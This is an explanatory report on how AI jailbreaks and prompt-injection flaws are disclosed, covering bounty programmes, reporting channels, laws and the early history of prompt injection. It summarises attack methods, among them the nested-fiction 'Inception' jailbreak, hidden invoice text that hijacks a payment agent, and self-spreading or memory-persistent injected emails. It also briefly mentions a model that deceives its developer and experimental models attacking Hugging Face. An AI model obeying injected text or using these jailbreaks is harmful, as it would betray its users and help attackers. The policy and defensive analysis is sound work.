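A filter offers little protection for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs the model can remove the filter. They can also fine-tune away the safety training at little cost. The developer cannot recall the old weights and has no established way to send an update to everyone with a copy. A company that has customised its copy may also be unable to use an update.

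Even a perfect patch might not help, since the person holding the vulnerable copy of the model may be the attacker. A firm patches its web server to protect itself, but someone who wants a jailbroken model to explain how to make a biological weapon has no reason to install a patch, and the potential victims may never have used the model. Prompt injection is more like an ordinary software vulnerability, because it often harms the agent's own user, who would want the patch.

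A private report of a jailbreak of a downloadable model is therefore most useful before the developer releases the weights. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the developer must test the model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

### One jailbreak, eight services

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on rival companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. In one, called Inception, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second one inside it where the model has no safety rules. It worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In the other, the user asks how the model should *not* answer a question, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden requests. This one worked on seven services.

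CERT/CC published on 25 April 2025, 50 days after notifying five of the companies, 38 days after notifying Meta and 17 days after notifying X. It wrote that various companies had changed their services, but the only company statement in its record is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in its architecture.

Software makers share problems too, as the manufacturers of early Wi-Fi equipment did, but they can usually identify the standard or component at fault. Two AI companies may have the same weakness without sharing any component that either could repair. Attackers can also use a model with public weights to develop an attack that works on a model whose weights are secret. Whoever finds such a flaw must report it to each company separately because, as Longpre and colleagues found, companies do not pass reports on by default. Each company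 then makes its own repair, so no single patch marks the end of the embargo.

### Does publication help attackers more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered AI research that people could misuse, such as a program that imitates voices, as well as the disclosure of particular weaknesses. They argued that AI researchers had borrowed the case for openness from software security without checking whether its assumptions held for AI.

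Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another, and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply a result but couldn't discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the common excuse that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing, and argued that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

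How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. These factors favor publishing software vulnerabilities, since a patch may take only weeks and many programs update themselves. Attackers can also often find the vulnerabilities independently.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than software. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, criminals committed fraud by using artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Software might detect a fake voice, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and checking every call would require surveillance and produce false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that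 publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities would. They did not count the other benefits of open science, which could justify publishing even when it harms security on balance.

Their factors give different answers for different AI systems today:

| Factor | Software vulnerability | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Way to strip safeguards from downloadable weights |
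|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Increasingly likely | Often, since any user can experiment | Likely, since methods are already public |
| Can they use it? | With an exploit | Often by copying a prompt | With some skill and computing power |
| Is there an effective fix? | Usually | A partial one, such as a filter | No reliable one after release |
| Does the fix reach everyone? | Only if users install it | Yes, at once | No |

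Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies best to the last column. It is less persuasive for a hosted agent such as Tally, whose developer can change the software that controls when it makes a payment.

AI tools have also changed what attackers can do since 2020. People now rediscover flaws more often, which led Project Zero to shorten its deadlines and makes secrecy less effective. But the same tools help less skilled people apply published research, which makes publication more dangerous. No measurement yet shows which effect is larger.

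### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

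OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics used the same analogy. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When he later released his own team's model in full, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that researchers needed access to them to build defences. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delayed publication by only about a month.

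Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, which had released a similar model, Grover, in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay had given OpenAI's partners time to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated text from the full version, which OpenAI was still withholding, only slightly more credible than text from the version released in August (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). Another team showed that extremists could fine-tune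 the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that its detector caught about 95% of the model's text. It considered this too low to rely on the detector alone, and in August it had estimated that a practical system might need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The delay may have helped prevent misuse, or the model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing.

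A software embargo can end when the patch is ready. OpenAI could not have built anything by November that would stop convincing text from fooling readers, so its delay led to studies and set a precedent but did not produce a fix.

Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

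### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

Some flaws involve no attacker, as when lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Cattell and colleagues propose a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which people could report such failures by comparing how a system behaves with how its developer said it was meant to behave.

The developer would publish an extended model card, a document describing what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the developer does not expect to fix soon. Someone who found a violation of the card would submit the inputs and outputs that show it. The developer would check whether these examples support the claim and then whether the behaviour violates the card. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data.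 An automatic system would keep testing for flaws from accepted reports, because they may return in a later version.

The panel is needed because everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one message is probably working as promised, and even thousands of missed messages may call only for more training data. But an easy way to get any message past the filter is a flaw. Claims of bias are harder to judge, because a reporter can pick unrepresentative examples and a developer can dismiss a valid complaint by citing statistics nobody else can check. A software researcher whose report is rejected can publish an exploit for others to run, but publishing a few biased answers would not settle whether the model is biased.

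What people can report as a failure depends largely on the model card. The developer writes the card, and can limit what is reportable by promising little in it. Cattell and colleagues would partly correct this by adding a use to the card once enough people had adopted it, even if the developer had not planned for it.

McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues tested the idea at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people examined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The judges rejected many of the reports for showing one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic problem. The organizers then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. By the end of the first day they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, because people could mass-produce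 them.

One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, though its model card implied that it supported this use. The developer responded by changing the card to exclude legal advice. This warns users who read the card, but it is a much weaker remedy than a patch because the model still answers. The judges also found that the organisers had set up OLMo's filter to prompt the model to refuse harmful requests instead of blocking them directly. Many reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the filter to the model.

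The judges came from the model's developer and its safety partner, so the trial gave little evidence about how an independent panel would work. McGregor and colleagues also did not settle what to disclose or when.

### Publishing sooner when nobody can fix it

In August 2026, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems adopted rules on timing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and pass three tests:

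- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce normally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of giving notice, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

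Suppose Transluce finds that Tally, the invented payment agent, obeys white text hidden in an invoice. Everyone agrees that an agent should not send a firm's money to a thief, thieves could use the trick immediately, and the company can fix it by requiring a person to approve every new bank account. The finding passes all three tests, so if Transluce told the company on 1 March, it would normally publish by 30 April. It might also warn other companies whose agents could be vulnerable to the same trick. But the broader weakness in how language models handle untrusted text has no specific fix and fails the third test, so one experiment can produce two findings with different timetables.

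Transluce's other class covers most problems with a model's behaviour, including manipulation, hate speech and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Transluce decides case by case whether to publish them and whether to give the developer notice. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

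A chatbot might agree with patients who want to stop taking their medicine. This is a behavioural flaw that involves no attacker. People may disagree about where sympathy becomes sycophancy, and the developer may not know a specific fix. There is a case for publishing at once, because sixty days of silence would probably not produce a fix, patients would go on trusting the chatbot during that time, and criminals would learn little from an announcement. Giving the developer a few days' notice before publishing would make more sense if the behaviour had begun with last week's update and the developer could restore the old version tomorrow.

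The security researcher Nicholas Carlini argued in *Why I attack* (2024) that the harder a vulnerability is to patch, the more a researcher should favour publishing immediately. He and his colleagues had broken Glaze, a tool that adds noise to artists' pictures to spoil them as training data for AI. Artists cannot update pictures that someone has already downloaded, and a company can keep those pictures until a way to remove the noise appears. The longer researchers waited to publish, the more artists would rely on protection that did not work. However, people can also use the published attack to remove the noise from pictures already online. Carlini was defending his own conduct after Glaze's creator had criticised him.

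Nicholas Carlini delayed publishing when a developer could use the time to fix the problem. He gave OpenAI 90 days to patch a way of extracting training data from ChatGPT. He also let OpenAI fix a method for stealing part of a model before he published it. Another group published the same attack a week after he did.

However, a flaw that is slow or impossible to repair should not always be published. As a student, Carlini found that he could change other students' enrolment at his university. The software was so old that nobody who had built it was still there to repair it. He kept quiet for years because students could not stop using the system and no other university was likely to copy it. A warning would have helped attackers without letting anyone avoid the danger.

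A jailbreak that gets a downloadable model to give dangerous help with biological weapons poses a similar problem. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request, among security vulnerabilities, but this one may have no feasible fix once the weights are public. Potential victims could not protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold details in such cases, especially for models that nobody can patch. Transluce could still announce that the safeguards fail without explaining how to defeat them, which would help other developers decide whether to release their own weights.

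## Who can report a failure in an AI product already on sale, and what happens next?

A rule about when to publish is of little use to a researcher who cannot get the developer to read the report. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The model gave him step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI had a bounty programme that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, and it told them to email problems with the model itself to a given address. He sent screenshots there and received only an automated reply.

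Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks fails outsiders at almost every stage. A researcher must find a company's reporting channel, accept its terms, and convince the company that the jailbreak is serious. If the same jailbreak works on other companies' models, someone has to tell those companies too.

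### Which companies accept reports

Barton-Cooper had an address to write to, but many AI companies do not publish one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found this in a study of 264 companies. The sample came from Gartner, a market research firm, which lists products in nine AI categories to help its clients decide what to buy. It ranges from the makers of the largest models to sellers of coding assistants and data tools, but excludes businesses that only put a chatbot on their website.

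The search for each company covered bounty platforms, web search results, the company's own site and the standard file in which websites list a security contact. There was no reporting channel in any of these places for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% had a policy but offered no money, and the other 21 companies gave only a contact address.

They then divided the 168 policies and contact pages into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and legal promises, and searched them for terms related to AI. Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks. The relevant passages contained 422 statements, which the researchers sorted by theme. Two researchers independently labelled 100 of the statements and scored 0.816 for agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them labelled the rest.

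The policies differed widely in which problems they accepted:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

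These numbers are too small to describe the whole industry. The 27% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues give for jailbreaks means that three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. But the pattern is clear enough to help someone writing a report. Companies readily accept a problem that breaks a familiar security rule, whatever the method. A researcher who has fooled Tally, the invented payment agent, would do better to report that a stranger can move a customer's money than to report a prompt injection. Barton-Cooper could not have reworded his report this way, because a model that explains chemical weapons has not exposed any customer's data.

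A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. The company behind the coding tool Cursor had no AI terms in its policy, yet it patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code on a user's machine. Piao and colleagues found 115 companies whose policies did not mention AI, and only seven that explicitly refused all AI reports. The 18% figure therefore measures how many companies state their position on AI reports, and more than 18% probably accept some.

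Researchers may also write to the wrong company. Many products run on a model that another company made, and users often cannot tell which one. If Tally's maker rents its model, it can add an approval rule but cannot retrain the model. About half of the model makers in the sample mentioned AI in their policies, but a much smaller share of the companies that build on their models did. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward reports to the model's maker or name their suppliers and point researchers to the right policy.

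### Do the policies lag behind?

Piao and colleagues also used archived web pages to trace changes in the 48 policies, and compared the dates with those of security research and of 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. They concluded that the policies came later than both. For example, researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The incidents go back to 2012, but the first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, and it excluded AI.

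Some delay is inevitable, since a company cannot list an attack before anyone has thought of it, but seven years for model extraction is still a long time. However, a company may have dealt with an attack before first naming it, by accepting reports under general terms or finding the weakness in its own tests, as the researchers acknowledge.

Comparing first dates also makes the result depend on a few early entries, one of which looks doubtful. The researchers say the software company Asana accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020, and conclude that the delay was much shorter for attacks on language models. Security researchers only began using that name for the attack in 2022, so Asana may have meant something else, or the archive may have misdated the page.

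The difference in problem types is more convincing than the difference in dates. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about them. Part of this gap comes from the database, which relies on press reports and public submissions. Journalists cover a chatbot that spreads a false story about a politician, but a company can fix a data leak without the public hearing of it. So the comparison shows that the policies leave out much of what the public complains about, but it doesn't show which problems do the most damage.

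The researchers collected policies until August 2025, and some large companies have since changed theirs.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google gave two reasons in its policy for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company still encourages people to report jailbreaks through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither offered space to explain how a jailbreak worked or any assurance of a reply.

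OpenAI's reason was that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) later announced a public bounty for some of these problems. The bounty covers text that hijacks another person's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. A doctored invoice that fooled Tally in one attempt out of ten would not qualify, although a thief who sent it to 1,000 firms could expect about 100 payments. OpenAI still excludes ordinary jailbreaks. Its examples of what it does not want to pay for include rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine.

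Companies have good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, since people can mass-produce them, as the DEF CON trial showed. AI flaws are also hard to fix with the kind of specific patch that bounties normally reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to train a filter to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if they are too optimistic about filters, the fact that a flaw is hard to fix is only a reason not to offer money. A company could still read the reports and answer the serious ones.

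### The terms of a bounty

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, but they only pay people they have accepted into a programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to the company's latest model with its filters. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets detailed answers, and uses an internal scoring guide to set the amount.

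OpenAI set a similar test, in which a single prompt had to get answers to five biological questions in a new chat without triggering its moderation system. In July 2026, OpenAI made this a permanent private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both require a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* applied it to every prompt, answer, finding and message. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe any jailbreak without permission, even one Anthropic has already dealt with.

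Neither programme sets a date when researchers may disclose a flaw. The companies can therefore again keep a flaw secret indefinitely, as developers could under CERT/CC's original procedure, and they now have a contract to enforce that secrecy. Researchers who refuse to sign receive no money and no access to the test. The agreements also do not make clear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

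The case for keeping some of this material secret is strong. A prompt that produces instructions for a weapon could do harm as soon as it was published, and an attacker might learn what to ask from the test questions. Details of the filters would help people get past them. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on a competitor's model, or on the same model with different wording.

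None of this is a reason to stop a researcher from announcing, months later, that a filter failed and the company repaired it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but allow a general account of the failure once the company has repaired the filter or a reasonable deadline has passed. They would also let participants notify governments and other affected companies immediately.

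They also object to the scoring. The company that wrote the filter decides how badly the filter failed, using criteria outsiders cannot see, and a high score is embarrassing because companies like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs. The essay gives no figures on how often companies score a jailbreak too low, and secrecy makes such figures hard to collect. Both men attack models as part of their work, so they would benefit from better rewards and more credit. They propose that companies publish the criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

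They overstate the problem when they write that someone outside the bounty programmes has no safe way to report a biological jailbreak directly to a developer. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for this purpose in January 2026. Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from the rewards of its programme on the bounty platform HackerOne, but its policy there, dated May 2026, gave an email address for reporting them. An outsider could therefore send Anthropic a report, but the company promised much less about what would happen next. Its policy commits it to acknowledging a vulnerability report within three business days, but does not make clear whether this applies to jailbreaks.

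### An open channel and a shared scale

Anthropic treats jailbreaks that help with hacking more openly. In June 2026 it withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 after reports of such a jailbreak led to a US government order (CNAS, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, 2026). When the model returned, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid.

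Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to government pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing makes that plausible, but the subjects also differ. Security professionals have published vulnerabilities for decades, and many of the techniques that Fable 5 blocks are part of their daily work. Defenders would gain much less from a published method of extracting instructions for a biological weapon.

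In the same announcement, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, on which it had worked with partners. It runs from 0, which is merely informational, to 4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
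- Breadth measures how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is 0 regardless of the other scores.

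Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner can find Log4Shell. So a jailbreak can become less serious as other tools gain the same ability, even if the model doesn't change.

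Publishing a flaw may raise its official severity, because a method that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum. A company could reasonably cite this when asking a researcher not to publish. A researcher whose report has gone unanswered could also cite it as a reason to go public, because that would make the flaw harder to ignore. The scale measures the danger at a given moment and cannot be used to decide who should be allowed to change that danger.

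A common scale would still make companies easier to compare if others adopt it. For now, it is a draft, it covers only hacking, and the developer does the scoring.

### One report for many companies

Reporting a jailbreak that works on several models takes a lot of paperwork. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found forms with between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight passed information between organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

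FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool that its developers released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Among the 49 experts they consulted, researchers asked for a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on them. The form therefore has only six required questions and up to 24 more that appear when relevant. People can report a problem without deciding whether it is a vulnerability or some other kind of flaw.

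FLARE-AI then suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The researcher chooses among them, and can also download the report and send it personally. Possessing child sexual abuse images can be a crime whatever the intention, so the tool asks about such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting it.

A report can go to CERT/CC, whose experts review it and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University. But at its launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and it cannot make them respond.

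Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up a clearing house, an independent organisation that would do the following:

1. It would check the identity of researchers and accept their reports throughout the year.
2. It would rate each jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited embargo.
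4. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from money that the developers had contributed, and release statistics on how long each company took to repair its models.

The third step would restore the deadline that the bounty agreements lack, and the statistics would let the public compare companies. But the clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, some of them for weapons, and share them with competing companies and several governments. Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, objected in 2001 that closed groups like this leak information. The clearing house's independence would also be at risk because the companies funding it could withdraw their money. For a model with downloadable weights, an embargo might end with no fix to announce.

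Developers already have a private arrangement for sharing information about failures through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a newer proposal for agents, under which organisations would confidentially share details of security incidents, misbehaviour and near misses. Companies would learn from one another's failures, but an outside researcher would still need somewhere to send a report.

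### What the law requires

The main reporting laws mostly set out what developers must report to the authorities and contain little about researchers. The strictest deadlines begin only after something has gone wrong.

| Law | Before release | At release | After harm or an attack | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; confidential summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Public report on the new model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
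| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | Public report on the new model | Report within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Notice to the European Commission once training passes a computing threshold | Technical documentation | Report of a serious incident without undue delay | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
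| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment against the Act's requirements | Declaration that the system complies | Report within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the gravest disruptions | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Assessment of security risks | No known exploitable vulnerabilities | Warning within 24 hours and fuller notice within 72 | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |

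According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, the California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Members of the public can report these incidents too, but a jailbreak that nobody has misused will rarely meet the definition.

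The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office to send the state legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act likewise defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the rules for high-risk systems were postponed, so the corresponding reporting duty will apply to few systems until late 2027.

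The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, comes closest to traditional vulnerability disclosure. A company must act when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product without the system owner's permission, even if nobody has yet measured the damage. Prompt injection against a customer's agent fits that description well, but jailbreaking a chatbot from one's own account may not. The Act covers apps and the servers they need, but generally not services that people reach only through a web browser.

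From December 2027, the same Act will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Any of the 96 companies without a channel would then have to create one if it sells covered products in Europe. The Act will also let anyone report a vulnerability to the national teams that coordinate such cases, whether or not attackers have used it. These provisions may be more useful to outside researchers than any of the duties to report harm.

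### Safe harbour and written records

A researcher who looks for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a call by 34 specialists for better protection of people who do this in good faith. Some companies offer this protection by contract, in a safe harbour clause. In the 264-company study, two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI contained such a clause, compared with 18% of the others.

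Such promises have limits. In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but reserves the sole right to decide what counts as good faith. It supports researchers' right to publish and never restricts them from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. But it asks them not to disclose a vulnerability in its own systems until it gives written permission, and it sets itself no deadline for doing so. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so researchers cannot be sure that the safe harbour covers jailbreak research. A company's promise also does not prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

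Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed bills in seven American states, including the laws that California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut have enacted. None of them creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protection, was mainly concerned with people who use AI models to test other systems with permission. It infers that developers who must plan for cyberattacks will refuse more of these people's requests. But Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes permitted tests.

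Fear of lawsuits may also affect the companies that receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of its model's risks could help someone prove negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report, or to accept it only under a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the bill.

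California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November gives companies' lawyers another reason for caution. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the suit concerns an attack by OpenAI's experimental models on the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the state's attorney general called the attack one of "80 known incidents".

Still, nobody has shown that a company ignored a jailbreak report for this reason. xAI may have failed to reply because nobody was reading the inbox. Ignoring reports is also a poor legal strategy, because the researcher keeps a copy of the email, and a court may treat it as proof that the company was warned. A clearing house would make ignoring reports riskier by keeping a dated copy of each one outside the developer's control.

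## Did early warnings about prompt injection change how AI agents were built?

Companies sold few AI agents before 2024, and by then researchers had already shown how an attacker could hijack one. That makes prompt injection the best test so far of whether publishing an AI failure early changes what developers build. Developers knew about the warnings but still launched agents. Most of the changes outsiders can trace limit what an agent may do, and few alter how its model processes text.

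### Why a model obeys the wrong text

An application built on a language model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any email or web page the task involves into one text, usually in that order. The model processes this text as a single sequence of word fragments and predicts what comes next. A developer can label the email as data, but the labels are only more text in the same sequence, and the model does not always treat the email as data.

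Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command and make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name and hoped that language models might one day offer the same separation. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for instructions and input, but it still followed instructions hidden in the input. In an April 2023 update, Willison judged true separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models were built at the time.

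*5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), a retrospective by the security company Preamble, traces the weakness to January 2022, when OpenAI released models trained to follow instructions. Earlier models only continued a text, so an attacker had no rules to override. If Preamble is right, the same training made agents both practical and easy to hijack, which would help explain why nobody has found a simple patch.

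### Found twice in 2022

Preamble's staff discovered the attack while testing OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), they reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. They sent more examples the next day and, on 19 May, suggested ways to reduce the risk. Preamble kept its methods private because the attack was so simple and effective. It also applied for patents on a defence that would tag each word fragment as trusted or untrusted. Preamble's accounts do not mention a fix by OpenAI.

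On 11 September, 131 days after that report, Riley Goodside demonstrated the same kind of attack on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained a different instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when he warned it that the text might be designed to trick it. Willison named the attack the next day. Preamble had kept its report private until someone else found the weakness, and published its correspondence on 22 September to establish its place in the history.

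The delay probably did little harm. As Preamble points out, the models of 2022 had no tools, memory or internet access, so injected text could do little more than spoil an answer. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. People soon got it to post absurd threats, which was embarrassing, but the bot had no access to anyone's email.

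The months of secrecy had not produced a known fix either. On 16 September, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had no reliable way to beat this one.

### Instructions left for a machine to find

Goodside and the people who teased the Twitter bot sent their text straight to the model. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered an attacker who instead leaves instructions in a web page, an email or a piece of code that the model will read later. They called this indirect prompt injection, and the doctored invoice that fooled Tally is an example.

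Researchers built mock assistants before products of this kind existed. The assistants could search the web, read the page a user had open, send email, look up contacts and keep notes between sessions, all with prepared content and no real accounts. In one test, a message made the assistant forward the same message to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might forward it again, like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved the injected text in its notes, and the text took effect again after a restart.

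Microsoft then launched Bing Chat, which let Greshake and colleagues try several attacks on a real product. They hid the injected text in web pages stored on their own computers so that the public would not come across it. They did not measure success rates, and their attack on GitHub's coding assistant was much less effective in larger programs. But the injected text often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, so the attacks required little skill.

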